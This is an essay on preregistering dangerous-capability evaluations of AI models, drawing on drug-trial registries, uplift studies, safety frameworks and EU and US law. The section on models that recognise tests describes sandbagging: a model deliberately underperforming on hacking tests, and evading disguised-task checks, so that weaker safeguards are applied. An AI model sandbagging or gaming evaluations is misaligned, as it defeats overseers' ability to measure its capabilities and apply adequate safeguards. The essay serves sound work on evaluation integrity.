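### A plan, line by line

The plan below is hypothetical, because none of PREP-Eval's worked examples is a dangerous capability evaluation. A developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer systems without human help. The developer tests this with "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find text hidden on a target computer.

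| Line | Entry | Abuse it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version chosen for release, with refusals reduced; identifier filed before the run | Testing a weaker model than the one released |
| Threshold | Solves 20% of tasks of this kind | Raising the threshold after a high score |
| Tasks | 100 independent tasks, with a hash of the full set | Swapping or dropping tasks that the model solves |
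| Elicitation budget | 20 staff-days and $50,000 of computing, on separate practice tasks | Cutting the work short when the model starts to do well |
| Attempts | One run of the set, with one attempt per task | Repeating the run and reporting the lowest score |
| Scoring | Automatic: the model submits the hidden text or fails | Regrading answers once the total is known |
| Exclusions | Rerun a task only if the target computer crashed; drop none | Discarding successes as flukes |
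| Decision rule | 13 or fewer successes rule out 20%; with 14 or more, the stronger safeguards apply | Calling an unwelcome score inconclusive |
| Reporting date | Within 30 days of the run, and before release | Publishing after the model is in use |

The model version is hard to register in advance because the developer should write the plan before the final version exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a solution. In March 2026, the researchers registered a protocol for unreleased models, along with a rule for choosing them. The models had to be mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, released after the registration date and listed on the OpenRouter website. The rule excluded small and special-purpose versions. Grok 4.20 was the first to qualify and became the main test. A developer could likewise register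 a rule, such as "the first version that finishes safety training", and add the identifier later.

The elicitation line also can't specify the final prompts, because staff can find the best ones only by working with the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a sensible approach for the institute's own tests, in which the plan covers the procedure for tuning prompts and tools but not the final prompts and settings. In the hypothetical plan, staff would freeze those prompts and settings before giving the model any of the 100 tasks.

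Evaluators would need to practise on tasks that are not in the final test. In its guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20 to 30% for the final test. At that ratio, 100 final tasks would require roughly 230 to 400 practice tasks, although the network adds that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. It also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, which would let a reader see whether the developer had abandoned a promising one.

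The number of attempts alone can decide the result. If a model has a 3% chance of solving each task at each attempt, it will solve about three of the 100 tasks with one attempt each and about 26 with ten. A patient attacker might well make ten attempts, so a plan that allows only one should explain why that is realistic.

Excluding tasks can have a similar effect. Suppose the model solves 16 of 100 tasks, which is too many to rule out a 20% success rate. If staff then drop four of the successes because the tasks were "faulty", the model has solved 12 of 96, which is few enough to rule it out. Each exclusion might be defensible. To avoid disputes over exclusions, the plan lets staff repeat a task only after a crash, which the target computer records whether or not the model was succeeding.

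### Why 13 successes

Suppose the model's true success rate is exactly 20%. It will solve 20 of the 100 tasks on average, but luck will sometimes give it far fewer. The chance of 13 or fewer is:

P(X ≤ 13) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.047, summing over k from 0 to 13

Here X is the number of tasks solved and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 100. With a true success rate of 20%, the chance of solving 14 or fewer tasks is 8%, so 13 is the highest score that rules out a 20% rate at the one-sided 5% level. The test is one-sided because it is meant to avoid clearing a dangerous model. A model that solved 18 tasks would not pass, because its true rate could easily be above the 20% threshold even though its score was below it.

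Now suppose the developer can run the test five times and report only the lowest score. If the five runs are independent, the chance that at least one gives a false all-clear is:

1 − (1 − 0.047)⁵ ≈ 0.21

| True success rate | Chance of passing in one run | Chance of passing with the lowest of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99% |
| 15% | 35% | 88% |
| 20% | 5% | 21% |
| 25% | 0.2% | 1% |

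The table also shows that an honest developer's model can fail the test even when its true rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 15% will fail about two times in three. The developer can reduce that risk by using more tasks, and can calculate how many it needs before starting.

Reporting the lowest of several runs worsens the error rate and also weakens the evidence from a pass. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures the strength of a result by comparing how likely it would be from a risky model and from an acceptable one. A pass in a single run is about 19 times as likely from a model with a 10% success rate as from one with a 20% rate, but less than five times as likely when the developer reports the lowest of five runs. Kaur wants developers to register the rates that a test could detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria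 before deciding whether to deploy a model.

These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks were 20 groups of five near-copies, a model that could solve one task in a group would tend to solve all five, so the test would provide only about as much evidence as 20 independent tasks. With 20 tasks, only a score of zero would rule out a 20% success rate. Repeated runs on the same tasks also tend to give similar scores, so the risk from picking the lowest of five scores would be between 5% and 21%.

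A developer might reasonably want the plan to allow a second test after a borderline score. Suppose a score of 14 to 27 leads to a second test with 100 fresh tasks, while 28 or more counts as crossing the threshold. If a score of 13 or less clears the model in either test, the total chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 20% rises to about 9%. Lowering the limit to 12 in both tests brings that chance back to just under 5%. The developer has to make this adjustment in advance, because adding a second test only after seeing a bad score just gives the model another chance to pass.

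### Bad tests with good plans

A developer could follow all of this plan and still learn very little, because registration doesn't make the tasks a fair test. A dangerous model can appear safe if the tasks are harder than a real attack or have little to do with one. If the tasks are easy, the developer can dismiss a high score as meaningless. A registered decision rule prevents this only if the developer accepts before the test that the tasks are good enough for it to act on the results.

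The plan also can't show how hard the staff tried. It records 20 staff-days, but not whether the staff were skilled or gave up on an approach that a determined attacker would have pursued. Suppose the model could solve 30% of the tasks with good tools, but the developer's tools get it to only 10%. It then has an 88% chance of passing, the same as a harmless model whose true rate is 10%, so a pass can't distinguish between them. Kaur makes the general point that if safe and unsafe models are equally likely to produce a safety test result, the result is no evidence either way, however many attempts were made.

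Publishing the plan helps somewhat with both problems, because outside experts can object to the tasks or the budget while there is still time to change them. Whether the developer has to respond depends on who receives the plan.

### Public and confidential plans

Most of the hypothetical plan could be public, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing the threshold, the number of tasks or the reporting date. The tasks themselves need protection, mainly because a future model might train on them, but also because those in a biological test could be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues let the developer withhold sensitive details from its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then adds a statement to the report.

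A developer that wants to keep its whole plan secret until after the test could publish a hash of the plan beforehand and release the text later. But it could write ten plans with different thresholds, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the plan that its result satisfied. A private file with a reliable date has the same weakness. A confidential plan is therefore much more convincing if an outsider knows how many plans the developer has filed.

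A trusted body can keep that count and compare the plan with the full results. Readers then have to rely on its judgement and on its willingness to displease a company whose cooperation it may need for the next test. They would have to take less on trust if the body published an index listing each plan's number, date and general subject, and later added whether the developer had followed the plan.

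*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* raises the possibility that withholding the result of a registered study reveals that the study found something dangerous. Publishing a standard notice for every test, and sending the details only to the trusted body, would make a withheld result less conspicuous. The notice would still have to give the public one result, whether the model crossed the threshold, or they would learn nothing from it.

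### A list of every test begun

A plan, whether public or confidential, helps only if the developer files it. A developer could run four hacking tests, see the model do alarmingly well on three, and publish only the fourth, along with its plan. The published test would be sound, but it would mislead readers as vilazodone's published trials misled doctors. Outsiders would have no list of tests, like the FDA's list of trials, to check it against.

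The closest proposal for AI would register models rather than evaluations. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments require developers to register each frontier model before public deployment. Each entry would include the methods and results of the developer's own evaluations, and the developer would have to check the entry twice a year. The registry would be largely confidential and would not set safety standards. Developers that broke the rules would face fines based on their annual turnover, and businesses that use frontier models would have to verify that the models were registered.

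The second penalty could be stronger, because the developer would lose customers without a regulator first having to build a case. But a developer would make its entry at deployment, when it already knows the results, and a regulator could not easily notice a missing test.

A government could close that gap by requiring developers to register each test when it begins. A short entry could give the model, the ability under test, the task set and the date, and the registry would assign it a number. The developer would eventually have to report a result or a reason for stopping for each entry, and account for all of them in the system card. If a developer ran the hypothetical test five times, readers would see five entries and know that the chance of a false all-clear could be as high as 21%.

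The hard part is defining what counts as a test. Developers run small checks on their models all the time, and a registry that listed every one would be useless. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already asks evaluators to label each log as a debugging, development or final run, so the duty to register could apply only to final runs. But a developer with a bad result might relabel the run as debugging. To prevent this, an outside body could keep the final tasks on its own computers and open them only to tests with a registration number. The body would then have its own record of every attempt.

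That wouldn't work for tasks that the developer writes and runs itself. A regulator could refuse to accept any test as evidence of safety unless the developer had listed it before running it, much as medical editors refuse papers on unregistered trials. Developers would then have good reason to list the tests they expected to pass. An alarming result from an unlisted test would stay hidden unless an inspector noticed the computing time it used or an employee reported it.

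## Advance commitments in AI testing so far

Developers don't yet have to list each test before running it, but some evaluators have made advance commitments. The clearest examples come from uplift studies, the AI tests most like drug trials.

### A registered trial in a real laboratory

The study of 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a registered plan. It found no significant benefit from AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, people with almost no laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff told all participants what to achieve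 but not how to do it.

The tasks used harmless materials to simulate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The registered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The relative success rate was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

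The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A less disciplined team could have made the cell-growing task its headline result. In that task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). But testing one primary and four secondary outcomes gives five chances of a lucky result. Because Hong and colleagues had named their primary outcome in advance, readers can tell that the cell-growing result was secondary. The abstract gives the null result first and labels the later pooled analysis as post hoc.

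Registration also lets readers see what changed:

- On the second day, the team added an easier pass mark to the entry task, because few people were passing it.
- It replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes.
- After the sessions had ended, it cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure. The small amounts of starting material it had supplied limited what anyone could produce.

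The team registered its full statistical plan after the trial began, so it deserves less weight than the original entry. But the team set both the plan and the new virus threshold before the analysts knew who had used a model. ChemoCentryx's executives, by contrast, chose which verdicts to question after seeing the results broken down by treatment.

The registration also fixed the times at which a statistician would take random numbers for the group assignment from a public US government source, so nobody could keep redrawing until the groups looked favourable.

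### Who could have stopped publication

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. However, the forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. The board had a legitimate purpose, since a paper on novices making viruses could itself be dangerous, but an industry body shouldn't help decide whether a study of its members' products is published.

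Registration might not have exposed a decision to withhold the paper. The team used AsPredicted, a website that dates study plans but lets researchers keep them private indefinitely. A dated plan is enough to show that a published study followed it, but AsPredicted, unlike ClinicalTrials.gov, doesn't give outsiders a list of unpublished studies.

### What would have counted as reassuring

The trial could show that models helped, but it was not designed to show that any help was too small to matter. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift studies should specify in advance the smallest effect that would be worrying and have a 95% chance of detecting it. They also want researchers to support any claim of safety with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand.

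Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase in performance. The confidence interval in the laboratory trial excludes an increase that large, but not a doubling. A developer that picked the limit after seeing the interval could nearly always find one that its model satisfied. The limit also determines how big a trial has to be. Starting from a 6.6% success rate, a one-sided test needs about 45 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, and about 440 to detect a doubling.

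Forecasts can partly substitute for advance commitments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of people without models and 27% of those with them would complete the core tasks. Forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, that finding would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Such a forecast doesn't commit anyone to act, but it makes the finding harder to dismiss later.

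### Newer models, old trial

No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have reported results. The closest work is *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND reexamined the earlier participants' conversations with models and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials.

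The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 completed the task, a success rate of 21%, so it looked as though most had failed at the bench. But many had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%.

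Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. This is a good reason to rerun the trial, but the result can't be predicted from it. The researchers chose this subtask after they knew the outcome, partly because they expected models to be useful there. Their work also shows why developers should keep raw records, since the original coding hid where participants had gone wrong.

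Computer-based studies have already produced different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. A developer who could choose between the two kinds of study after seeing the results could support either conclusion.

A large developer could afford to repeat the trial. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors says that it cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. He proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the cheaper tests that developers run on each model still predict what people can do with it. This approach would suit only models whose safeguards the developer can tighten after release.

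Most other uplift studies contain much less that readers can check. When Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, they found small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. They call preregistration essential and want national AI institutes to host a restricted-access registry, where independent reviewers would examine a study's methods before data collection.

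### The UK institute's private plans

Before it took its present name in February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its use of preregistration. Staff finish the plan and a draft report before they start work on the model. According to AISI, the plan covers the risk being studied, the tasks, the scoring, the analysis and the kinds of headline claims to expect.

The institute's stated reasons are mostly practical. Evaluators may have only a week or two before a release, so finishing a plan beforehand leaves them less to do in that time and gives research directors and outside advisers time to object. A draft report could also limit selective reporting, because removing a result from it would leave a gap. But the institute had not yet decided what scores would mean that a model had crossed a threshold, and described defining them in advance as an eventual goal.

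AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, covers the search for better prompts and tools. Its checklist includes choosing a baseline and a type of analysis, running a pilot, and keeping practice tasks separate from test tasks. Researchers report negative as well as positive results, but to colleagues, mainly so that nobody repeats a failed experiment.

These are sensible rules, and the institute has no product to sell. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says the institute also has a team whose job is to challenge its methods and claims. But the same document says the work is too sensitive for the institute to publish its methods in full, so outsiders can't compare the plans with the reports. The institute also can't fill the gap left by developers, because it lacked the capacity to test every released model, as AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*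 acknowledged.

### Safety frameworks as partial plans

Developers publish their safety frameworks before testing, which gives the frameworks some of the value of a registered plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

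The scores involve judgement and measure written promises rather than what companies do. They cover the 2025 frameworks, some of which have since changed. Still, the scores on individual criteria show which parts of an evaluation plan the frameworks lacked.

| Part of a plan | Strongest commitments | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| How often to test | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven of 12 scored 10% or less |
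| How to get the most out of a model | OpenAI 90% | Five scored 0% |
| Outside input into the test plan | Nobody above 25% | |
| Outside repetition of tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | Lower |
| Freedom of outside evaluators to publish | None | All 12 scored 0% |

The thresholds are often vague. Stelling and colleagues found that companies relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. A company can publish such a threshold years ahead and still decide, after seeing the score, whether the model has crossed it.

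Companies can also rewrite the framework. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a more conditional one. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful rivals continued, the world could end up less safe. It also said its models had come close to some thresholds, but that the science of evaluation could not establish whether they had crossed them.

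The first argument may be right, and the company made the change openly and added outside review in some circumstances. The second is harder to accept as a reason for weakening a promise. Ambiguous results were foreseeable, and a company with a good plan decides beforehand how it will handle them. A drug company that dropped its primary outcome because the results were hard to interpret would get little sympathy, even if it announced the change.

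A framework could be much more specific. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, has blanks for the score on each benchmark that would trigger fuller testing. A committee would have to approve any change at least two weeks before it took effect. The public would learn of the change only when the company adopted it, but could still find the old thresholds in the company's public record of past versions.

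### European law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Its safety chapter requires them to write a framework with measurable risk tiers, send it to the Commission's AI Office, and explain each revision in a changelog.

They must also send the office a report on each model by its release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five transcripts might show that a model kept refusing to answer, but they are far too few to verify a score. The code doesn't require developers to file a plan for each test beforehand or to keep every transcript.

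The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble the FDA's inspections more than a trial registry, because they are used only when officials suspect a problem or choose to look.

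### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact sensitive details but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

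A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a violation is easier to prove when a company has registered an exact pass mark than when it has promised to use its judgement.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have gone further by requiring developers to keep enough information about specific tests for outsiders to repeat them. Developers would have had to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

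Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could look for discarded test runs if the developer had kept records of them. An auditor who only compares the developer's conduct with a vague framework will struggle to identify a breach.

The table compares the two most developed sets of AI rules with those for drug trials.

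| | Before the test | After the test | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' rule, 2005 | Entry for each trial, with its primary outcome | Nothing | Yes |
| US law on drug trials, 2007 | Entry for each covered trial, up to 21 days after the first patient enrols | Results of each covered trial, normally within 12 months | Yes |
| EU code of practice | General framework | Report on the model, at or soon after release | Summary only if needed |
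| California's SB 53 | General framework | Summary of risk assessments, by release | Yes, with redactions |

The AI rules are closer to the 2007 law than to the editors' rule. Their timing is better than the 2007 law's, since a drug can be on sale for a month before its results appear in the registry. But a drug company must report each covered trial separately, while an AI developer summarises its own assessment. Neither the European code nor the California law has an equivalent of the registry entry that the editors required from 2005. A safety framework is more like a drug company's general policy on running trials than the protocol for a single trial.

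A developer in California that ran a test five times and published only the lowest score might break the state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the state would probably learn of the other four runs only if an employee reported them. SB 53 protects such employees from retaliation in some circumstances.

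## Differences between drugs and AI models that matter for registration

Developers could object that registries suit drugs because a drug stays the same for years, has a specific use and can't tell when somebody is testing it. None of this is reliably true of an AI model. A registry can adapt to most of these differences, but it can't stop a model from behaving differently in a test.

### A product that keeps changing

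The pill a company sells contains the same molecule it tested in phase 3. But an AI developer may change a model several times between writing a test plan and releasing it, and users can make the released version more capable by giving it new tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A test plan that specified the original software would have been badly out of date.

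The problem is worse for uplift studies. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these studies can take months, while frontier models advance from week to week. A developer could follow its registered plan exactly and still report on a model that hardly anyone uses anymore.

One answer is for the developer to file a standing protocol once, then add a short entry each time it tests a new version.

| Standing protocol | Entry for each version |
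|---|---|
| The dangerous ability and its threshold | Identifier of the model |
| Rule for drawing fresh tasks | Tools and instructions, frozen before the final run |
| Scoring and decision rule | Number of attempts |
| Changes that require a new test, such as a major new tool | Date of the run |

The developer could still revise the protocol, but the registry would keep the old version, as ClinicalTrials.gov does. Readers could then see whether the developer had changed the threshold just before a model reached it.

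Some AI researchers already register their work this often. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) studies ways to steer a model by altering its internal activity. The researchers filed a dated plan before every paid experiment, stating what would follow from a null or unwelcome result. Software later checked the paper against the plans, and two of the preset rules produced verdicts that the researchers admit they would have preferred to avoid. The example shows that registering each run is practical, but because the researchers ran these checks on themselves, it doesn't show that a company with a product to sell would do it honestly.

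Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier uplift studies. Researchers would run another human trial as a spot check, or when the estimate passed a preset limit. This is sensible, but the formula needs many past studies that measured uplift in the same way, and the developers' studies they reviewed measured it in different ways.

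### Cheap and repeatable tests

A drug company would struggle to run a phase 3 trial in secret and then register it as new, because the trial takes years and involves many hospitals. A developer can run an automated test on an AI model in an afternoon, look at the score, and then register a plan that the model is sure to pass. Such a plan would be worthless even with a genuine registration date.

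*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* concludes that ordinary preregistration can't protect research on a model that is already available. It proposes registering the plan before the model exists. To test whether this would stop manipulation, the researchers used questions with known answers. In one task, models had to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The researchers took the right answer to be none, because the reviews predated public chatbots. Some combinations of prompts and settings nevertheless made a model report a false effect. In about 73% of those cases, the same combination did not produce the false effect on the next model. In the registered test on a new model, six of seven combinations failed to produce it.

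A developer testing its own models would probably get less protection, because successive models from one company are likely to be similar. The method still blocked at least half of the manipulations when the researchers used models from a single provider. But their tasks involved classifying text, whereas a developer with a dangerous model would be looking for settings that made it fail. Outsiders also may not know when a developer finished training a model. Tasks held by an outside body would be safer, since the developer couldn't try them in advance.

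Outsiders with suitable access can also repeat an AI test and keep a complete log for far less than a second drug trial would cost. But an exact repeat doesn't show whether the result holds under other conditions. If a developer tried 50 settings and reported the one that gave the lowest score, that setting will probably give a low score again. The outsider should therefore also change the prompts and use new tasks to see whether the score stays low.

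### Following a surprise

A phase 3 trial starts with a specific claim about what a drug does, but a general-purpose model may have abilities that nobody thought to test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study based partly on interviews with 20 experts, notes that the FDA mostly judges medical devices in narrow contexts and suggests that regulators may need new, exploratory methods for AI. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation*, a memo from an American policy group, warns that listing all of a base model's possible harms in advance may be intractable.

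If testers running a chemistry evaluation notice that the model has found a way around the computer's security controls, they should investigate immediately. A plan that required them to finish the chemistry questions first would be dangerous.

Registration allows drug researchers to report unplanned findings, such as the excess of heart attacks in the VIGOR trial of Vioxx, if they label them as unplanned. AI testers could respond to an unplanned sign of danger immediately, with further tests or stronger safeguards, but not clear a model on an unplanned sign of safety until a registered test on fresh tasks had confirmed it. This fits the argument by Vaccaro and colleagues that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They would relax the usual statistical corrections for testing many outcomes, because strict corrections can hide real risks.

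*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, is an example of honest labelling. The researchers ran small exploratory probes, then registered a second phase to test the hypotheses those probes suggested. They acknowledge that this makes the second phase less of a prediction. Readers can therefore give the results somewhat less weight, which they wouldn't know to do if the paper had presented every hypothesis as planned from the start.

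### What a plan gives away

Publishing the plan for an AI evaluation could be dangerous in a way that naming a blood-pressure trial's primary outcome is not. A plan for a biological test, for example, might reveal which step in making a weapon the testers expect a novice to find hardest. Leaving such plans out of a public registry may not solve the problem. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* suggests that a novice could use the gaps to work out which subjects researchers considered too dangerous to list. It adds that this argument may prove too much, since it would count against any clear account of the field.

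Sealed filing, in which only a trusted body sees the full plan, deals with much of the danger. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart recommend treating the assumptions behind a safety test similarly. Developers would publish these assumptions unless doing so might alert attackers to a new method, and outside experts would assess them.

Software might reduce the number of people who need to read a sealed plan. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes AI programs that would search a company's code for banned research and show human inspectors only the relevant findings. A similar program could compare a sealed plan with the test logs. Inspectors would have to ensure that it ran every time and that nobody could trick it, two difficulties Scher raises about code review.

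Sealing a plan does less to stop a developer from training to the test, because the developer may have written the test. A drug company cannot design a drug to spare only trial patients from its side effects, but a developer could train a model to refuse or fail the 100 tasks in its plan while leaving most of the underlying ability intact. This is another reason for an outside body to write and hold the final tasks.

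Governments can also keep too much secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide which results would bring a model under closer review, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Hacking tasks need to stay secret, but if the pass mark is also secret, officials could change it after seeing a score, just as a developer could.

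### Models that recognise a test

Patients may take their pills more faithfully, or feel better, because they know they are in a trial. Trials control for this with a comparison group, because patients on placebo also know they are in a trial. AI tests have no equivalent control for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Barnett and Thiergart's paper on the limits of evaluations describes a model that recognises a hacking test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer might then apply weaker safeguards than the model needs. Training the model on correct solutions may reveal the hidden skill, but only if somebody already knows the solutions, so it won't reveal methods of attack that no human has thought of. Evaluators can also give the model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved. If it takes the chance, they have found a problem,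 but if it doesn't, it may be safe or may have recognised the trap.

Registration can't stop a model from deliberately underperforming, because it restricts the testers' choices and not the model's. If a dangerous model held back and solved only 10 of 100 tasks, an honest developer could follow its registered plan exactly and still conclude that the model was safe. The plan could at least include checks for such sandbagging and state which results would invalidate the test. For example, testers could disguise half the tasks as ordinary work and compare the scores on the two halves. A large gap would invalidate a low overall score, even if the developer wanted to rely on it. But a model that recognized the disguised tasks as tests could do equally badly on both halves and pass this check too.

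Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent than any drug for AI models that behave differently when tested. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them, and researchers reported the problem after measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, whereas a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Better documentation of laboratory tests would not reveal the problem in either case, so developers also need to monitor how models behave in ordinary use.

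### Approval before release

The FDA can make companies produce evidence because it can keep their drugs off the market. AI Now Institute's memo finds that AI companies face no equivalent barrier to market. It adds that doctors and insurers are a second check on drugs, because they can refuse to recommend or pay for one they think doesn't help. Most AI users choose a model without any such intermediary, and AI companies publish system cards themselves, without needing a journal to accept them.

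The people at risk also differ. A patient who takes a drug accepts some danger, and the side effects usually harm only that patient. An engineered virus may harm people who never used the model that helped to make it. These victims can't protect themselves by choosing another product, and their doctors would have no reason to report the illness as a side effect of AI.

AI models lack a required approval step before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute would create one by requiring developers to demonstrate safety first, with independent audits as part of the process. *Certified Safe* (2024) also urges governments to consider approval seriously, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has called for an FDA-style system, according to *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026). If approval were required, developers could register their tests when applying for it, as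 drug companies do in the EU.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against requiring approval for AI models. It responds to Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who had said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe". Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that became available in Europe three years before the FDA approved it in 1968. The FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, so even a short review could take up much of a model's useful life. The essay also argues that a model has no single use to approve, that big companies cope with paperwork better than small ones, and that licensing might violate the constitutional right to free speech.

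Some researchers who are more sympathetic to approval share parts of this criticism. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, partly because regulators would struggle to define the product. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that compliance costs could favour large companies.

These are serious objections to making developers wait for permission, but they are much weaker against registration. Filing a plan for a test that the developer already intends to run takes little time, and nobody has to approve it. Small companies could be exempt. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, and a standing protocol for each company would suit that approach.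 But if developers don't need approval to proceed, they lose little by failing to register.

The United States has recently had something like an approval requirement for AI models, but without a written standard against which developers could register a test. Trump's June order let developers offer the government access to some models for up to 30 days before their release to trusted partners, and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. Within weeks the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called this licensing in all but name and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. In July the departing White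 House adviser Sriram Krishnan insisted that "There will not be an FDA for AI", as quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

A body run partly by the industry might write a registration rule. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that companies and the administration might agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies promised in December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. Still, an auditor who insisted on seeing test plans dated before the results could create a small private registry at each company.

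### A handful of companies

Only six companies made the December promise, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. With so few developers, researchers have little chance of measuring bias by comparing rival companies' trials, as Oostrom did. An outside evaluator that offends one developer may lose a large share of its work. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a regulator may depend on the companies for expertise, as the FDA sometimes does.

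But a small industry is easier to inspect. The FDA inspected only about 1% of trial sites in the years for which estimates exist. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher cites this precedent when he proposes placing auditors inside AI companies to enforce an international halt to some research. These auditors could also check a dangerous capability evaluation against its registered plan on the day the developer ran it.
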